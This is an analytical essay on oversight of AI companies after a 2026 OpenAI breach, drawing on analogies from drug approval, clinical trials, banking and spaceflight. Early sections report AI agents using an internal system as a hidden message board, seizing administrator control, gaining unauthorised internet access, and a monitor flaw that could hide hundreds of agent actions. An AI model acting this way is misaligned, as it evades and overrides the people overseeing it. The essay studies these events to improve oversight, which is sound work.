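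On 27 June the responders worked out that agents were using the internal system as a message board. By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it on 5 and 6 July, while staff were repairing the same system. According to a New York Times report, reproduced in part in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the two employees' warning reached top executives, but no new security measures followed.

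An overseer who relied on management's summaries would probably not have learned about the message board or the warning. The managers writing a summary may not have known what the responders had found, and executives who had just rejected the warning had little reason to pass it on. The overseer might have found the message board in the full incident records and learned of the warning by interviewing staff.

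Outside testing might not have helped. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, and could examine a version without safeguards and read its raw chain of thought. METR (2026) published its results on 26 June, after OpenAI's communications and legal staff approved the post. That same day, agents in OpenAI's tests took administrator control of the internal system. Testing the model through a remote connection could not have shown METR what was happening inside OpenAI.

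### What the safety committee knew

When OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, it announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026), so the committee presumably knew about the breach by then. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI was also regularly briefing the committee on its stricter controls and their effects.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the unauthorised internet access in May, the June alert or the agents' takeover of the internal system. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to answer this question in its first annual report. If nobody told the committee, OpenAI needs a rule about which incidents staff must report to it. If the committee knew about the takeover and let the tests resume on 7 July, its members either misjudged the danger or received too little detail to recognise it.

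OpenAI is writing a new protocol for misbehaving models. It will define which behaviour staff must report to their superiors, which teams respond and who can pause a test. OpenAI's description of it does not set a level of severity at which someone must tell the committee. This seems a serious omission, because the committee cannot use whatever authority it has over testing if it learns about a dangerous test only afterwards.

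The OpenAI Foundation is a defendant in California's lawsuit alongside the company, so the committee's records may become public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that the 80-plus incidents in the complaint are cases OpenAI reported to the attorney general, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. It would help to know whether and when the committee saw the same list.

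In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

### Part-time directors without known staff

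The committee's members are part-time, and the three known reports about OpenAI's problems in the summer of 2026 total 189 pages. OpenAI's report on the breach is 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood Research wrote 91 pages on the agents' behaviour and 61 on OpenAI's monitoring. A diligent director could read all of this, but not the evidence behind it, which includes everything the agents wrote to each other.

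Even the specialists could not read everything. METR and Redwood delegated much of their analysis of the breach to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

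The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. By September it had recruited people to run its grants for medical research and for making society more resilient to AI, but had no chief executive. It announced its grantmaking hires but none to help oversee the company, though it may have made some without announcing them.

Most outside directors of large companies are part-time, so part-time service is not a decisive objection in itself. The difference between those directors and OpenAI's safety committee is in the help they get. Under US law, the audit committee of a listed company appoints and supervises the outside auditor, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. The restructuring agreements let the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but OpenAI has not published any similar right for the safety committee, though one could exist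 in the committee's unpublished list of authorities.

A few full-time analysts could read incident records every week and tell the committee which ones to ask about. The foundation could ask the company to lend it analysts now, but it would do better to hire its own, since employees on loan might hesitate to criticise managers they expect to work for again.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

When METR and Redwood investigated the breach, OpenAI asked them to study only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers spent six days on site and could explain how the agents had cooperated during the attack, but the earlier warnings and the June decision not to stop the test fell outside that period.

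METR and Redwood also each had one researcher review OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

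On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four groups of assessors, whose terms differ considerably. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

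| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Whom it may question | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Staff OpenAI has approved; it can ask for others | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, and test and monitoring records from that run | Not specified | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
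| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results and safety-case documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Findings, but no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined further | Not specified | Lessons and findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

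Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, on how test results inform release decisions. That would be especially useful to the safety committee, because the first four projects mostly examine models and tests rather than what managers do with the results.

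A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. The new assessors can see how a model behaved during training, which is an improvement on testing a nearly finished product from outside.

### How this compares with the promise

Employees can usually ask colleagues for help, read internal discussions and follow up on something unexpected, but the assessors can do much less of this. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to comments by Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety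 researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

The warnings before the Hugging Face breach are a good test of these terms. Apollo could probably have found the agents' messages if OpenAI's monitors had flagged them. It would have had more trouble learning about the two employees' emails. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee whose warning executives had already rejected might well decide not to contact Apollo.

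Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

These terms are better than those of the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, when METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They improve less on the terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because METR could already tell readers of that report whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions.

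thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The programme may still satisfy a separate commitment. OpenAI says the assessments support its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro, and that accord asks for independent assessments of safety controls, not employee-like access.

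Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. Its researchers will help OpenAI fix problems during training, which may make models safer but leaves Goodfire poorly placed to judge them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly declined.

### Why companies limit access

AI companies fear that assessors could take secrets to their rivals, which is reasonable since METR alone has worked with four competing developers. Apollo's agreement also lets OpenAI withhold information for security reasons or when sharing it is technically infeasible. A published description of an unfixed flaw could help attackers, or even another model trying to escape.

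These reasons justify strict control over what leaves the building, but are less convincing as grounds for stopping assessors from choosing whom to interview. During the summer review, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the premises. Assessors could read internal discussions under similar conditions. They would still remember what they had read, but OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

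OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Starting with small projects makes sense when nobody has much experience running such assessments. But Altman had promised employee-like access without mentioning a pilot stage, and OpenAI has not said when it will provide that access.

### Anthropic's equivalent

Before Altman made his promise, Anthropic had pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. A red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had already worked inside the company for about three weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

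Much less is publicly known about the terms of Anthropic's programme than about OpenAI's. The most useful details would be whether evaluators can read internal messages, approach any employee in confidence and publish criticism without the company's approval. It also matters who receives the unredacted findings. If these went straight to Anthropic's trustees, the trustees could compare them with the company's own safety reports.

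## Do advisory bodies and research leads improve safety? The evidence

Even with full access to a company, a council, committee or research lead can make its models safer only by learning of a risk, judging it correctly and getting people to act on that judgement. The action must reduce harm, and it must be one those people would not have taken anyway.

### A chain of five links

The table uses invented probabilities. Each one applies only to the risks that passed the previous step, so multiplying all five gives the share of serious risks for which a company's safety committee reduces harm.

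| Invented case | Learns of the risk | Judges it correctly | Is heeded | Changes the outcome | Reduces harm | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 12% |
| Management nearly always listens | 80% | 70% | 95% | 50% | 70% | 19% |
| Management nearly always listens, but the committee hears of few risks | 20% | 70% | 95% | 50% | 70% | 5% |

At the starting point, the committee succeeds at least half the time at every step, yet it reduces harm for only about 12 in 100 serious risks. If management begins to follow 95% of its sound advice, the figure rises to 19. If the committee also stops hearing about most risks, the figure falls to 5, less than half the starting level, though the company could still truthfully report that it follows 95% of sound advice.

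The steps also affect each other. Managers who must obey a committee have a reason to tell it less. A committee that people obey can do damage if it judges badly, by holding back a safe model or approving a dangerous one that nervous managers would have delayed.

The calculation counts only the harm a committee reduces by intervening, so it leaves out problems that staff fix early because they expect the committee's questions.

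### Which links the AI evidence supports

| Link | Evidence that it can hold | Evidence that it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the risk | Government researchers found ways around Anthropic's early safeguards | OpenAI's incident leaders did not know in early July 2026 that agents were using an internal system as a message board |
| Judges it correctly | OpenAI's wellbeing council warned that minors would get into erotic chats, and the age check did misclassify many of them | OpenAI's responders advised in June 2026 that stopping the cyber test was not required |
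| Is heeded | Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee twice requested delays and met no pushback; Axon kept facial recognition off its cameras | OpenAI's executives rejected two employees' warning about monitoring; Axon announced Taser drones after its board had opposed a smaller trial |
| Changes the outcome | Anthropic changed its safeguards after government tests | OpenAI's managers had reasons of their own to hold back adult mode and GPT-6.1 Astra |
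| Reduces harm | Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks a reported attack more than 99% of the time | Nobody has measured the effect on actual attacks |

Most of the evidence is about whether people listen to advisers, because advisers and executives can describe that to a court or a reporter. It is much harder to tell whether the advice was right. The council's warning about minors is unusual because a separate figure, the age check's error rate, supported it. If the two models that OpenAI's committee delayed would have caused no trouble, the committee misjudged them, even though management agreed to the delays.

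Showing that a body changed an outcome requires knowing what the company would have done without it. The changes Anthropic made after government tests come closest to showing this, because the testers reported specific flaws that Anthropic had not found, though its own staff might have found them later. The limited release of Mythos is weaker evidence that Anthropic's trustees made a difference. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* attributes the restriction to the model's ability to expose security flaws, a danger that management could see without the trustees' help.

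The evidence for the last link is the weakest. If weaker models can do what the new classifier stops Fable from doing, as Anthropic argued, an attacker can switch models. The change also followed a government order, so even if it had prevented attacks, it would be weak evidence that advice improves safety.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Serious AI incidents are still rare, and few companies build frontier models. Suppose that one release in 50 causes a serious incident at companies without a safety committee, and that a committee halves this rate. Researchers would need about 2,300 releases from each group of companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 20 releases from each group, they could expect no incidents in either.

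Secrecy also distorts the record, because both quiet successes and unquestioning approvals go unreported. A count of known cases could therefore make these bodies look better or worse than they are.

There is also no comparison group, because no two frontier companies differ only in their committees. Comparing one company before and after a change is little better. OpenAI made its safety committee independent of management in September 2024 and had its worst known incident less than two years later. But its models had become far more capable in the meantime, which could explain the incident whether or not the committee improved safety.

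The companies that worry most about safety are also the most likely to create such bodies, which makes it hard to tell whether the bodies themselves improve safety. This problem arises in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got the best grade for governance and accountability (B), followed by OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C−). These three also got the best grades for current harms, a category that covers safety tests of models, privacy and incident handling.

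This pattern would appear if good governance made AI safer, but also if cautious founders tended both to set up unusual trusts and to spend more on safeguards, with neither causing the other. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly over safety before they created the trust. The pattern also does not hold below the top three. The Chinese developer Z.ai got an F for governance and a C− for current harms, while Meta got a higher grade for governance (D+) and a lower one for current harms (D−).

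### What twelve companies put in writing

Researchers can rarely observe decisions, so they have mostly studied documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

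Each criterion gets a score from 0%, for a framework that never mentions the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A partly addressed criterion gets 25%, and a well-addressed one gets 75%. Firm promises score higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two others checked the scores for consistency across companies.

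The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% in governance, where the median was 20%. Companies therefore seem to neglect governance measures that their competitors have already committed to on paper.

| What the framework provides for | Highest scores | Other companies |
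|---|---|---|
| A committee that advises management | OpenAI 90% | Meta and Naver 25%, Anthropic 10% |
| An executive responsible for risk | Anthropic 75% | Eight companies 0% |
| Oversight by a board committee | OpenAI and Naver 90% | Anthropic 25%, nine companies 10% or less |
| Oversight from outside the board | Anthropic 75%, for its trust | Google DeepMind 10%, ten companies 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50% | Seven companies 0%, including OpenAI |

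All these scores are based on written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria are also mostly about whether a process exists, so a company could score well for hiring an auditor who knows little about AI.

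Two results show that a score can differ from what happens inside a company. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for board oversight but only 10% overall, so its board would be overseeing a very limited set of rules. Google DeepMind lost points on advice because version 3.0 of its framework replaced the names of three review councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", although at least one of the councils, the Responsibility and Safety Council, was still reviewing projects.

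The scores also go out of date quickly. They rate Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of these frameworks uncertain, partly because they are new and no standard outside audit exists. It cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

### Rules that weaken without notice

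A committee that holds a company to its framework is only as useful as the framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of a revision identified each commitment that had changed and the direction of the change. For 64% of the important changes, it did not. Under a more lenient standard, which gave credit for mentioning the general subject, 30% still went unannounced. By the strict standard, companies were more likely to leave out weakened commitments (70%) than strengthened ones (52%).

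An AI system made the first pass at classifying the changes, and Zhu checked about a third of its classifications individually. No second person coded them independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Some weaker rules may also be improvements, since companies can learn that an old threshold made no sense. But advisers can't argue against a change they haven't noticed, and part-time overseers who rely on a company's announcement would miss many changes. Anthropic avoids this problem for its main policy by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision.

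### A stop that nobody has used

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test than whether a power is written down. They want AI companies, and those who fund, regulate or use them, to answer three questions publicly. Who inside the organization can reject a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

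A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or that independent observers have seen tested. A company can also admit that its power to stop has been neither used nor tested in this way. The paper calls an unused, untested power "a claim, not a fact". Kolter's testimony gives a number, two, but no dates. Anthropic's trustees are not known to have removed a director over safety.

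The requirement for a test is the most useful part because it doesn't depend on an emergency. A committee could give an unannounced order to halt a minor release, and observers could time how long the company took to obey. This would show whether the engineers know whose orders to follow, but it would leave open the harder question of whether the chief executive would accept an expensive halt.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that the number of decisions changed after a challenge matters more than the number of stops. Frequent stops may come from careful supervision or from poor work earlier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could publish the number of changed decisions without revealing anything about a model.

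The paper offers little evidence that its proposals work. It lists 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, as illustrations and warns that they do not establish effectiveness. Three of its four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Evidence about results has to come from fields with more decisions and better records.

### Drug approval: agreement is not influence

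The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote in public on difficult decisions about medical products, but it does not have to follow their advice. In a 2019 article in the Milbank Quarterly, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross examined all 376 committee meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action went against the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. In three-quarters of these disagreements, the FDA was stricter than its advisers.

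In a 2023 article in JAMA Health Forum, Daval and colleagues looked only at FDA committees on human drugs, from 2010 to 2021. They found that the FDA granted approval after 97% of votes in favour and 33% of votes against. Some of the drugs approved after a vote against may have deserved approval by then, because a manufacturer can come back with more evidence.

A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of influence. FDA scientists read the same trial results as the committee and often reach a view before it meets. If they would have approved all of those drugs anyway, the 97% would reflect no influence. The same problem would affect any figure OpenAI published on how often its leaders accept the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

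The FDA overruled its advisers when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020, 10 of 11 committee members voted that the main evidence did not show that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it the next June because it cleared a protein from the brain that might be linked to the disease. Three committee members resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer gave up on the drug in 2024.

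The committee could not stop the approval, but its reasons were public, and Medicare could refuse to pay. An AI company could get some of the same benefit by publishing advice it rejects, since large customers and insurers could then act on it. The comparison is limited because FDA committees advise a regulator that does not sell the drug, while most AI advisers report to the company that wants to launch the model. The FDA also gets results from controlled trials, which do not exist for the long-term effects of a frontier model.

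### Clinical trials: the people who see the results first

Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians. The committee sees how patients on each treatment are doing while the trial is running, usually before the trial's sponsor or the treating doctors can. If one group is doing much worse, the committee can recommend stopping the trial. The sponsor normally makes the formal decision, but would find it very hard to justify continuing.

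One of the best-known cases is a trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors were already prescribing such drugs widely, expecting them to save lives. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on a placebo. In 1989, the monitoring board had recommended ending this part of the trial well before its planned end.

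This case supports nearly every step in the chain. The board saw the deaths and judged them correctly, and its advice was followed. Based on the placebo group, about 37 more patients died than would be expected if everyone had taken a placebo. Without the board, the trial would probably have continued and caused more deaths.

Monitoring committees can also stop a trial too soon because early results look good, and chance often inflates those results. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that ended early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same questions that did not stop early. The relative risk in the shortened trials averaged 0.71 times that in the others. If a full trial found that a treatment cut the risk of death by 20%, a shortened one would typically suggest a cut of about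 43%.

AI companies face the same temptation, since they can retest a model until it passes and then launch it. They could adopt the usual remedy of setting the number of tests and the passing score beforehand. They could also let overseers see the raw results before management summarises them.

The statistics used in clinical trials apply less well to AI. A committee overseeing a heart trial can count dozens of deaths, while an AI committee may have to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. The AI committee also has no placebo group, although it can compare a new model with the previous one.

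### Banks: whom the risk officer reports to

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at just over 70 large US bank holding companies. The index covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less risk of extreme losses and better returns during the crisis.

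A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid bad mortgages, so self-selection is a problem here as it is with AI companies. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. This strengthens the case, but a new, more cautious chief executive could have caused both the higher score and the lower risk.

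*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. Ordinary measures of good governance mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results. This is consistent with Whitehead's remark in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that most of the failing banks had met the criteria for good governance on paper.

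The useful lesson for AI companies is that a head of safety who briefs the board directly can tell directors about a weak monitor even if the chief executive would prefer to wait. This reporting line would be easy to copy, and it addresses the first link in the chain, where AI overseers seem most vulnerable.

But a bank's risk officer mainly protects the bank's own money, so shareholders and sensible managers have a reason to listen. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company. An AI risk officer may therefore meet more resistance than a bank's, even with the same title and access to the board.

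Formal power did not always help in banking either. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Spaceflight: the warnings before Columbia

Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel could examine NASA's work and make recommendations, but it could not stop a launch. In April 2002 its departing chair, Richard Blomberg, told Congress he had never been so worried about the space shuttle's safety. He was more concerned about later flights than the next few, because NASA was putting off improvements to save money.

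On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 earlier flights with usable images, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them.

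The panel had warned about budgets and ageing equipment, but not about foam. It had noticed a general decline without identifying the particular danger, so it did not predict the accident. A NASA manager who took all of Blomberg's testimony seriously would still have had no reason to cancel that flight.

Before a NASA launch, flight controllers answer "go" or "no-go" in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. That power did not help against a risk that everyone had learned to accept. Zhu cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who explained the earlier Challenger disaster by arguing that specialisation kept any one part of NASA from seeing all the agency's departures from the rules together.

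OpenAI's responders were in a similar position when they saw odd behaviour from agents and concluded that the test could continue. A full-time reviewer who collected reports of odd behaviour from every team might have seen a pattern that no single team could. The panel's history also shows that advisers can be dismissed. The New York Times reported after the accident that NASA had earlier removed five of the panel's nine members, some of whom thought the agency wanted to silence them. NASA said it wanted newer people.

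Columbia is a single accident, so it cannot show how often safety panels fail. NASA also knew much more about what a dangerous flight would look like than AI companies know about a dangerous model. The public inquiry into Columbia could reconstruct who knew what, while outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI for the history of the Hugging Face breach.

### The case for a benefit

An advisory body that rarely steps in could still be worthwhile if it sometimes prevents a very large disaster. Suppose a committee and its staff cut the yearly chance of a disaster costing $100 billion by a tenth of a percentage point. That would be worth $100 million a year on average, far more than their salaries are likely to cost. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm done by delaying a model that might help doctors or catch software flaws.

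Evidence from other fields also suggests a way to achieve this. Heart-trial monitors saw raw results before the sponsor did, and the better-performing banks had risk officers with direct access to the board. AI companies can copy both arrangements without new laws. Government testers have found specific flaws that a company then fixed, so at least some outside reviewers know enough to be useful.

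### The case against, and false reassurance

Sceptics reply that companies eventually yield to commercial pressure. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three settle conflicts in favour of their financial interests. A Harvard Law Review article points to what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", in which market pressure and weak legal protections gradually weaken a company's social mission.

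The best support for this view is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger line, according to the Future of Life Institute. The first three had safety councils, committees or trustees at the time, but whatever these bodies advised, they did not keep the pledges intact.

Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that money determines the outcome in every case, because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at an awkward time. But a company can delay one model by some weeks and still refuse any rule that might make it stop for a year. The record so far is consistent with advisory bodies improving individual releases but having little effect on the overall pace.

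A more serious objection is that a weak check can be worse than none. The invented committee from earlier reduces harm for 12 in 100 serious risks. If its existence reassures lawmakers and they drop an inspection that would have dealt with 15 others, three fewer risks are dealt with than if there were no committee. This could happen even if the committee's members were honest and competent.

Oversight has failed in other industries. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Enron's investors relied on accounts signed by a well-paid outside auditor. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a similar failure if AI companies publish fluent answers to the paper's three questions, because markets may take the answers as a sign that somebody is handling the problem.

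Good ratings can reassure people too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad tests and its work with outside testers. The Hugging Face breach happened the same month. The reviewers were not complacent, since they gave even the leader only a C+, but they could not tell from their evidence that OpenAI had left its monitors off.

There is little sign so far that these bodies have falsely reassured governments, given California's lawsuit and the bills drafted in Congress. False reassurance may be a bigger danger inside the companies. An executive who knows an advisory group has reviewed a model may look less closely at the results, and the group's members may assume the executive will make the final judgement.
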